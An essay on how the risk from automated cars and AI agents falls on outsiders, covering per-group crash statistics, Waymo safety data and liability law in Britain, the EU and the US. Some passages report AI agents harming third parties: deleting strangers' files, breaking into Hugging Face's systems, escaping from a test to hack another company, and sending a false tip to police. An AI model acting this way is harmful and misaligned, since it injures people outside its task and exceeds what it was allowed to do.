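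Feedback from users and paid raters may make today's agents more willing to harm outsiders, but this is conjecture, and the size of any effect is unknown. Many raters would mark down an agent that they saw destroying someone's work. An experiment could settle the question by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks. The first copy's raters would see only what the user sees, while the second copy's raters would also see what happened to everyone else. If the second copy then did less damage to outsiders in new tasks, the difference would be due to what the raters saw.

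Developers could also collect preferences from people who are not users. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But a language model had simulated the citizens, and the test measured answers to forced choices, not actions. Showing raters the damage is a more direct remedy, and it is easy in simulated tasks because the developer who invented the folder knows what was in it.

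## How to measure who actually bears the risk

When training divides the risk, nobody can read the division off the design. People can only learn it by counting who gets hurt, and they have to count each group separately. Suppose human drivers in a city cause the deaths of 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. A fleet of automated cars that drives the same distance has a different record:

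| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

The fleet's operator could truthfully advertise 30% fewer deaths, but the fleet also transfers risk to pedestrians, whether or not anybody intended it. Ten more pedestrians die each year than before, and their share of the deaths rises from 20% to 43%.

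### Why "safer than a human driver" is not enough

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a lower total should not be enough to justify putting such cars on the road. They propose six criteria for an acceptably safe automated vehicle:

- It is at least as safe overall as a human driver in comparable conditions.
- It does not move risk on to vulnerable groups.
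- It does not drive in ways that would be negligent in a person.
- Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards.
- It meets regulators' limits on particular risks, as well as on the total.
- It raises no serious problems of ethics or equity.

The negligence criterion protects individuals in a way that a count of total deaths cannot. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining victim dies because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A good record would not excuse a human driver who did that, and Koopman and Widen think it should not excuse a car company either.

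They also want safety figures to include crashes that are legally someone else's fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car. The law usually blames the driver behind, but the robotaxi has put that driver at risk too.

The main reply is that delay kills people too. Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, modelled the choice between introducing slightly safer cars soon and waiting for much safer ones, and found that waiting usually leads to more deaths. In the example above, each year of delay results in 30 more deaths on balance.

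Koopman and Widen argue that nobody knows early on whether a fleet is saving lives. When they wrote, each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles, while American drivers averaged about 74 million miles per death. Approving cars on the promise of future safety therefore puts current road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

The case against delay is strong once the fleet's lower death total is well established, but a regulator does not have to choose between a full launch and a ban. Suppose that on unlit roads at night, human drivers kill 10 occupants and 4 pedestrians, while the fleet kills 6 and 15. Keeping the fleet off those roads would leave 44 occupant deaths and 19 pedestrian deaths across the city, a total of 63 instead of the 70 under a full launch. The restriction would also remove the transfer of risk to pedestrians, but the regulator would see the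 need for it only by keeping separate counts. If the extra pedestrian deaths were spread evenly over the city, no such restriction would help, and the regulator would have to weigh 40 fewer occupant deaths against 10 more pedestrian deaths.

### Calculating a rate for each group

The calculation has four steps:

1. Define the groups before looking at the results, so that nobody can merge them to hide an increase.
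2. Measure exposure, usually as the number of miles the fleet has driven.
3. Choose a benchmark, meaning the human drivers with whom to compare the fleet.
4. Calculate the ratio of the two rates, with a confidence interval, for each group.

If the fleet has *a* crashes in *m* miles and human drivers have *b* crashes in *M* miles, then

rate ratio = (a / m) / (b / M)

and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

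k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

A ratio below 1 means the fleet is safer for that group. If the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference. Small counts make k large, so the interval is widest for the groups with the fewest crashes.

In the invented city, the ratio for all deaths is 0.70, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.95. For pedestrians it is 1.50, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.64. A standard test would therefore find the drop in total deaths statistically significant, but not the rise in pedestrian deaths. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant increase for any group" while ten more pedestrians died each year. A regulator applying Britain's draft Principle 6, which rules out a disproportionate increase in any group's risk, should check whether the top of each group's interval is low enough.

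The choice of benchmark can affect the result as much as the number of crashes does. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, deaths per mile differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. The age of the cars also matters, because if new automated cars have automatic emergency braking and most human-driven cars don't, the braking could hide the fact that the computer drives worse than a person. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature, in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off.

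Miles driven by the fleet are only one measure of exposure. Crashes per fleet mile reflect the danger each robotaxi mile brings to cyclists, but a cyclist's yearly risk also depends on how many robotaxis are on the road. If cyclists avoid a street because of the robotaxis, the crash rate falls even though the street is no safer.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes the mileage that these calculations need. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Human Progress gives the same reductions of 82% to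 92% that the British government cites.

In September 2026, Waymo released figures covering 271.3 million miles through the end of June. The table gives the number of crashes in which anyone was injured. The intervals are approximate and treat the expected number as exact.

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) |
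| With cyclists | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.07–0.27) |
| With motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 0.19 (0.09–0.37) |
| Rear-end, between vehicles | 88 | 169 | 0.52 (0.42–0.64) |
| All | about 182 | about 1,023 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |

Crashes with people not enclosed in a vehicle make up about 13% of the total for Waymo's cars, compared with 20% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars had moved risk on to these people, that share would be higher than for human drivers. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions.

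The figures do not show whether the person hurt in those collisions was Waymo's passenger or someone in the other vehicle. The federal reports that Waymo takes its counts from list the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people injured. Outsiders therefore cannot use these totals to check how the risk is divided between the user and other drivers, which is what much of the philosophical dispute is about.

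The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a more independent study in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes in about 50 million driverless miles with police records from the same urban areas. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower. Its rate was 91% lower for hitting another vehicle from behind and 40% lower for being hit from behind, though the 40% difference could be chance. The study therefore found no sign that Waymo's cars provoke more rear-end crashes.

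For vulnerable road users, the study had too few crashes to settle anything:

| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

Each interval includes both a large reduction and an increase of more than 50%. One more pedestrian crash would have doubled the first ratio. Teoh and colleagues' judgement about which crashes to count matters most here, because they classed only 6 of the 39 pedestrian crashes across all companies as even possibly reportable.

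### How far the result depends on the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark of 65 expected cyclist crashes works out to 0.24 per million miles, while the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, based on police records, is 0.05. The two benchmarks also differ about fourfold for pedestrians and threefold for motorcyclists. The next table applies the lower IIHS rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This is only a rough check, because Waymo counts injury crashes and the IIHS rates cover all police-reported crashes.

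| Injury crashes with | Waymo | Expected at IIHS rates | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 23 | 0.31 (0.15–0.64) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 14 | 0.66 (0.34–1.26) |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 14 | 0.58 (0.29–1.17) |

The reduction for pedestrians is clear with either benchmark, but the reduction for cyclists and motorcyclists could be due to chance with the lower one.

Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but that would raise the rate by only about half. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense, whereas the IIHS figures cover whole urban areas. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a robotaxi in central San Francisco should be compared with human drivers there, but it cannot adjust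 for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk onto pedestrians, and fairly good evidence that it has not shifted risk onto cyclists or motorcyclists.

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, although federal law requires the reports and anyone can download the data. Companies sometimes leave out the details that matter most to a victim. Cruise, a former competitor, did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and regulators imposed a consent order.

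The results also come from only a few cities. Teoh and colleagues found that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Neither they nor Waymo included freeways in the comparison, and Waymo's cities have little snow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

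The published figures also do not break pedestrians down by age or disability. Detectors in published tests miss children more often than adults, so a fleet could protect adults much better than children, and its overall pedestrian figure would not show the difference. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, but one crash cannot establish a rate. With only seven pedestrian injury crashes in total, even a perfect breakdown by age could not yet show whether children are less well protected.

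Empty cars also complicate the totals, because having no passenger to injure lowers total harm but does not make pedestrians safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Somebody was injured in 66% of the more serious human-driven crashes, in 44% of those involving an occupied driverless car and in 14% of those involving an empty one. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes did, and that its airbags open even when the car is empty. That is a good defence of the overall result, but a separate rate for pedestrians avoids the problem.

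Some harms never appear in crash counts. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes 74 incidents in which, according to San Francisco's fire department, robotaxis got in its way. No one proved that any of these incidents injured anyone, but a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can delay an ambulance, and the patient waiting for it bears the risk. Eleven of the incidents happened near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually large number of emergency calls. A fair test of whether the district bears too much of the risk would compare incidents per call.

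### How many miles it takes to rule out more deaths

Deaths are the most important harm and the slowest to measure. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles can therefore be 95% confident only that its rate is below

3 / n

Suppose human-driven cars kill 0.23 pedestrians per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. To rule out a worse rate, a fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles (3 / 0.0000000023) without killing a pedestrian, nearly five times the distance in Waymo's latest release. A single death would raise the requirement to about 2.1 billion miles.

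City streets are more dangerous than the national average, so comparing a fleet with local drivers takes fewer miles. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To rule out a higher rate than that, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash of any kind. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. If a third of the fatal crashes killed a pedestrian, ruling out a higher rate of fatal pedestrian crashes would take about 410 million miles without one.

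Evidence on total deaths will therefore always arrive before evidence on any one group. A regulator who approves a fleet as soon as the total looks good won't yet know who bears the remaining risk.

Proving that a fleet is more dangerous takes even longer. If it killed pedestrians at one and a half times the national rate, it would have to drive about 7 billion miles and kill about 24 people before the 95% confidence interval excluded the national rate. That is about eight more deaths than human drivers would have caused over the same distance. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, so the early miles would be weak evidence about the cars currently on the road.

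### What testers can learn sooner

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so their rates become informative sooner. But injury rates are an imperfect guide to deaths, because a rare fault can cause a few very severe crashes. Koopman and Widen give the example of a faulty software update that spreads to every car before anyone can withdraw it.

Simulation can test dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. A tester who only replays human crashes is unlikely to think of what happened in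 the Cruise crash, where another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over with her underneath.

Incident reports can reveal such surprises, and they cover companies that publish no mileage. Jang used them to compare the mix of crash types, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes. But these shares don't show how often each type of crash happens. If a fleet halves every other kind of crash and has as many pedestrian crashes as before, the share involving pedestrians rises even though no more pedestrians are hurt.

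The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified the automated car as the one that struck the other party in 7 of those crashes. Regulators should therefore rely on recorded measurements wherever they can.

Paired tests are the best way to examine how a car treats different people. A tester runs the same scene twice and changes only who is at risk, for example by replacing an adult-sized dummy with a child-sized one behind a parked van. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes 0.2 seconds later for the child travels 2.7 metres further before braking. If it brakes later for the child in 70 of 100 pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test injures no one. Researchers used the same method on ChatGPT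 Health and on language models deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian.

If a company knows the scenes in a paired test beforehand, it can train its cars for them, so regulators should keep some scenes secret and run them before approving a car and after each major update. The test measures behaviour, so it cannot show how many people a fleet will injure. Once the cars are in use, regulators can use injury rates to check whether the differences in behaviour matter on real roads.

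### Harm from AI agents that nobody reports

Online platforms publish error rates, though these are hard to compare. For AI agents, outsiders usually have neither a count of the harm nor a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks performed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the language model inside it. Agents need their own evaluations because a model that is harmless in conversation can still delete a stranger's files once it has the tools to do so.

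Most of the agents also did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but companies responded substantively for only four of the 30 agents. Some developers have since disclosed more, as Anthropic did about its models' actions on real websites, but they have not given a rate for customers' agents.

Complaints from users cannot fill the gap. A user who loses a file knows which agent was working and can report it from the same screen, but an outsider first has to notice the loss, realise that an agent caused it and find out whose agent it was. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that even Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken into its systems, and that OpenAI took four days to discover that they were its own.

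Suppose users report half of the harm they suffer. Among outsiders, one in five notices the harm, a quarter of those realise that an agent was responsible, and half of those manage to report it. The company then hears of only 2.5% of the harm to outsiders. An update makes the agent more careful with its user's property and less careful with everyone else's:

| | Harm to users | Harm to outsiders | Total harm | Reports |
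|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 525 |
| After the update | 600 | 1,600 | 2,200 | 340 |

Reports fall by 35% while total harm rises by 10%. A company that judged the update by complaints would think it had succeeded, and training on those complaints would push the next version further in the same direction.

A better method is to have reviewers check a random sample of completed tasks for effects on people other than the user. Under the 3/n rule, reviewers who find no serious harm to outsiders in 3,000 tasks can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000. An agent that completes 10 million tasks a week could still seriously harm outsiders in up to 10,000 of them. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on tasks in which the agent deleted, sent or submitted something, and count these separately. A log may not show that a deleted folder mattered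 to somebody, so reviewers would sometimes have to ask its owner. Developers should publish the number of serious harms per million tasks, with one figure for users and another for everyone else.

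## Who pays when the harm occurs

When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the cyclist suffers the injury, but the company that runs the car, its passenger, or the many people who contribute to an insurance pool may pay for it. Liability law determines who pays. It also affects how much reason the company has to be careful, and therefore how many cyclists get hurt.

### What each rule gives an operator reason to do

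Suppose that slowing down beside parked vans costs the operator 50 per trip and cuts the expected harm to outsiders from 100 to 20. This precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by 80 at a cost of 50. Whether the operator has a financial reason to take it depends on the liability rule.

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, an operator that skips the precaution considered here is negligent. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. With pooled insurance, many people pay into a fund that compensates victims. The pool in the table charges every operator the same levy.

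| Rule | Operator's cost without the precaution | Operator's cost with it | Cheaper choice | Harm to outsiders | Part they pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 50 | Skip it | 100 | 100 |
| Negligence | 80 | 50 | Take it | 20 | 20 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 70 | Take it | 20 | 0 |
| Equal-levy pool | Levy | Levy + 50 | Skip it | 100 | 0 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the precaution worthwhile, but they differ on who bears the remaining 20, which is the unavoidable risk. Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing for it, so the cyclist bears the loss. Negligence also requires the cyclist to show what a reasonable designer would have done, which may mean arguing about a planner weight that only the company has seen.

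Strict liability also affects how many trips the operator runs, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Consider a trip that brings in 60, requires 50 in spending on care, and still causes 20 of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful operator does not pay for that harm, so it earns 10 from the trip. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose 10, so it would not run the trip.

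A strict rule can backfire if it covers only machines. Suppose a human taxi driver causes 100 units of harm per trip but pays only for the half that comes from carelessness, while a careful robotaxi causes 70 and pays for all of it. The taxi's cost is then 50 and the robotaxi's is 70, so passengers may choose the more dangerous ride because it is cheaper. Holding both to the same rule fixes this.

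### When the operator pays too little

Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if the operator expects to compensate more than 50/80, or 62.5%, of the harm it does. A small company that would go bankrupt after paying half its claims saves only 40 by spending 50. If outsiders report just 2.5% of the harm an AI agent does them, as in the earlier invented example, the operator saves only 2. Compulsory insurance can solve the bankruptcy problem if the premium depends on how safe the system is, but it doesn't help victims who never learn what happened to them.

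Damages are also a poor measure of harm. In England, the family of a child who dies instantly can claim little more than a fixed bereavement payment and funeral costs, while a child who survives with brain damage may receive millions for lifelong care. Compensation for lost earnings is higher for people who earn more. A planner that minimised the damages its operator owed would therefore give a child's death less weight than a severe injury, and would allow more risk in poor districts than in rich ones. Designers should take their harm estimates from injury data, as the Munich group did.

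### Sharing the cost among all users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a tax or compulsory insurance that would pool the cost of crashes among all users, perhaps partly according to mileage. The scheme would cover cars whose owners had maintained and updated them and had not tampered with them.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin considered charging the user whose car crashes, but rejected the idea because it would make responsibility depend on luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that a careless driver who kills a child deserves far more blame than an equally careless driver who meets no child, while a driver entirely without fault deserves none. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, since everyone who takes a car out knowingly puts others at some risk. Nagel's view would then make even the most careful driver gravely guilty after a fatal accident. They think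 this is absurd, and that a user should be held responsible only for taking the risk.

They also would not blame users for failing to intervene once the cars are good enough that people cannot usefully do so. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and few people could stay alert for something that rare. In their view, a state that held such a user responsible for a death would be defaming that user.

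The proposal pays victims without ruining an unlucky user, but an equal levy weakens the incentive to be careful. In a pool of a million users, someone who pays 50 extra for a car with the precaution saves the pool 80 but lowers their own levy by less than 0.0001. If everyone therefore skips the precaution, each pays 100 per trip in levies, when 70 would have covered the precaution and the remaining harm. Charging more for models with worse records would largely fix this.

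Users also don't write the software. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that manufacturers should pay in some cases, such as when they knowingly sell a car with a serious defect, and that some liability encourages them to improve their cars. But they want to limit that liability, because too much could stop companies from developing cars that save lives. They leave open where the limit should be. The limit should at least not protect a company that skips precautions worth more than they cost.

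A further objection is that charging the full levy seems unfair to Burri's driver, who finds walking painful and so has less choice about travelling by car than other people do. But a state can easily subsidise her premium, whereas a car could give her more physical protection only by putting more risk on the pedestrian in front of it. Differences in moral liability can still affect who pays, even when they are too small or too uncertain to determine where a car steers.

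### What money cannot repair

An operator may not be entitled to impose whatever risk it likes, even if it pays for every death it causes. Suppose a fleet raises a cyclist's risk from 6 to 8 and sends every cyclist a payment that most of them would have accepted for the added danger. Cyclists who agreed to this exchange would have little to complain about, but these cyclists had no chance to refuse. Robert Nozick observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people may cross others' boundaries whenever they compensate them, they can pay the lowest acceptable price and keep all the benefit of the exchange. He added that some harms frighten people even when they know they will be compensated.

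Payment is an even weaker justification after a death, because the person who died never receives it. The money can support their family, but it cannot restore the years they lost. A survivor with a permanent disability can use it to buy care and equipment, but still loses the life they had planned.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a liberal state may not trade one person's right to life against benefits to others, however large, so their defence of self-driving cars requires that no group's risk rise. On this view, a fleet that cuts the cyclist's risk from 6 to 4 may be permissible even before we consider compensation, but paying compensation cannot justify a fleet that raises the risk to 8.

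A company with a safer fleet still owes compensation to a cyclist it hits, because everyone gained from the lower risk while the cyclist bore the loss that remained. Strict liability or a compensation pool can return part of that gain to the victim. Under a negligence rule, the victim gets nothing if the company was careful.

### Who pays under British and European law

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate anyone injured in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself, whether they were inside or outside it. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, although their own carelessness can reduce the payment. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. If an owner altered the software or ignored a safety-critical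 update, the policy may exclude the owner's injuries, but the insurer must still compensate bystanders.

This keeps the main benefit of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's scheme and adds pressure on the maker, but only if insurers sue. If proving a software fault costs more than the claim is worth, they will absorb the loss and raise premiums instead. The Act also does not specify when a car that drove faultlessly has "caused" an accident, which could matter to a cyclist who swerved into such a car.

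The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets any injured person, including a bystander, claim compensation from the manufacturer. The victim must show that the product was defective, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assessment takes account of reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

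The directive covers only harm caused by defective products, which leaves much of the unavoidable risk with the victim. A car that is far safer than a human driver may not be defective if it hits a cyclist in a situation no reasonable design could have handled. Other rules may cover such injuries. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so an office worker could not claim under it for work files that an AI agent deleted.

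A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before commercial release. Testing is a gap in product liability because a company can defend itself against a claim by showing that it never put the product on the market. That defence may cover an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems.

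### What American lawmakers propose

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft is not law. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum standard, so states could go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

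It makes sense for developers to pay when better training would prevent the harm, because one change protects people from every copy of the model. Who should pay also depends heavily on whose intention counts. Nobody wanted Claude Haiku to send a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, so that harm was clearly unintended. A user who approves deleting a stranger's folder intends the deletion, but not the loss of the stranger's only copy. A rule that excused developers whenever the user clicked "yes" would reward them for getting permission from the user instead of the folder's owner.

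Other bills divide the cost differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
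- The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, as the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) explains. A company that deploys a system would count as its developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. An opposite approach would give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and greater openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this option a "carrot". Immunity may encourage companies to disclose problems they would otherwise hide. But it puts them in the first row of the table, where only the auditor can make them take the precaution and outsiders bear any remaining harm.

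### When a user's agent injures a stranger

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares how AI agents work with the existing legal rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent has the authority the principal gives, plus implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. For example, an agent told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. If the principal set a $100 limit and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

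That last step doesn't work for software, because software has no money and courts can't punish it. The loss has to fall on the user, the operator, the developer or the stranger. Agency law also encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that outsiders know who is answerable. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected this disclosure. Without it, an outsider may have nobody to sue.

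The stranger may have several claims in tort, which does not require a contract. The user may have been negligent in letting an agent delete other people's files without checking its work. The operator or developer may have been negligent in omitting a safeguard, or may have supplied a defective product. Even careful employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but that rule applies only when a person committed the wrong. English law does not treat an AI system as a person, as Pinsent Masons point out, so the stranger cannot simply treat the agent as an employee.

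However, a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The claimant was a customer who had relied on what the chatbot told him. A stranger whose files disappear has no such relationship with the company and would often have to establish first that it owed them a duty of care.

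In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that does not bind the courts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which covers harm that nobody intended. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that existing law can largely handle such cases without a special regime.

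According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* explains that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms that occur later. Both points apply to an agent that is built on a general-purpose model and works alone for a user, so liability depends on what counts as foreseeable, which judges will have to decide in the hardest cases. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, and that published incidents put companies on notice. Their argument is persuasive, but it gives developers a reason not to publish incidents. Lawmakers who rely on foreseeability should therefore make reporting compulsory.

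Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement also expands on duties that an organisation cannot discharge by delegating the work. Such duties may help a hospital's patients if an AI system triages them badly. They usually depend on an existing relationship, so they offer less to the owner of a deleted folder. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines step by step, by analogy. Until they do, a stranger with a small loss would have to pay for the lawsuit that settles the question.

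American courts may reach some of these issues sooner. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Unlike a state, most individual victims cannot afford such a case.

Britain's insurer-first rule would be a good model for agents. The operator's insurer would compensate the outsider who was harmed, then recover the money from the developer if the model was unsafe, or from the user if they had switched off a safeguard. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage people from using agents if companies cannot manage or insure the risk. Insurers cannot set a sensible premium while developers don't publish how often their agents harm outsiders. A legislature could begin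 with agents that can delete, send or submit things on other people's systems, and require their operators to give insurers figures on how often these harms occur.
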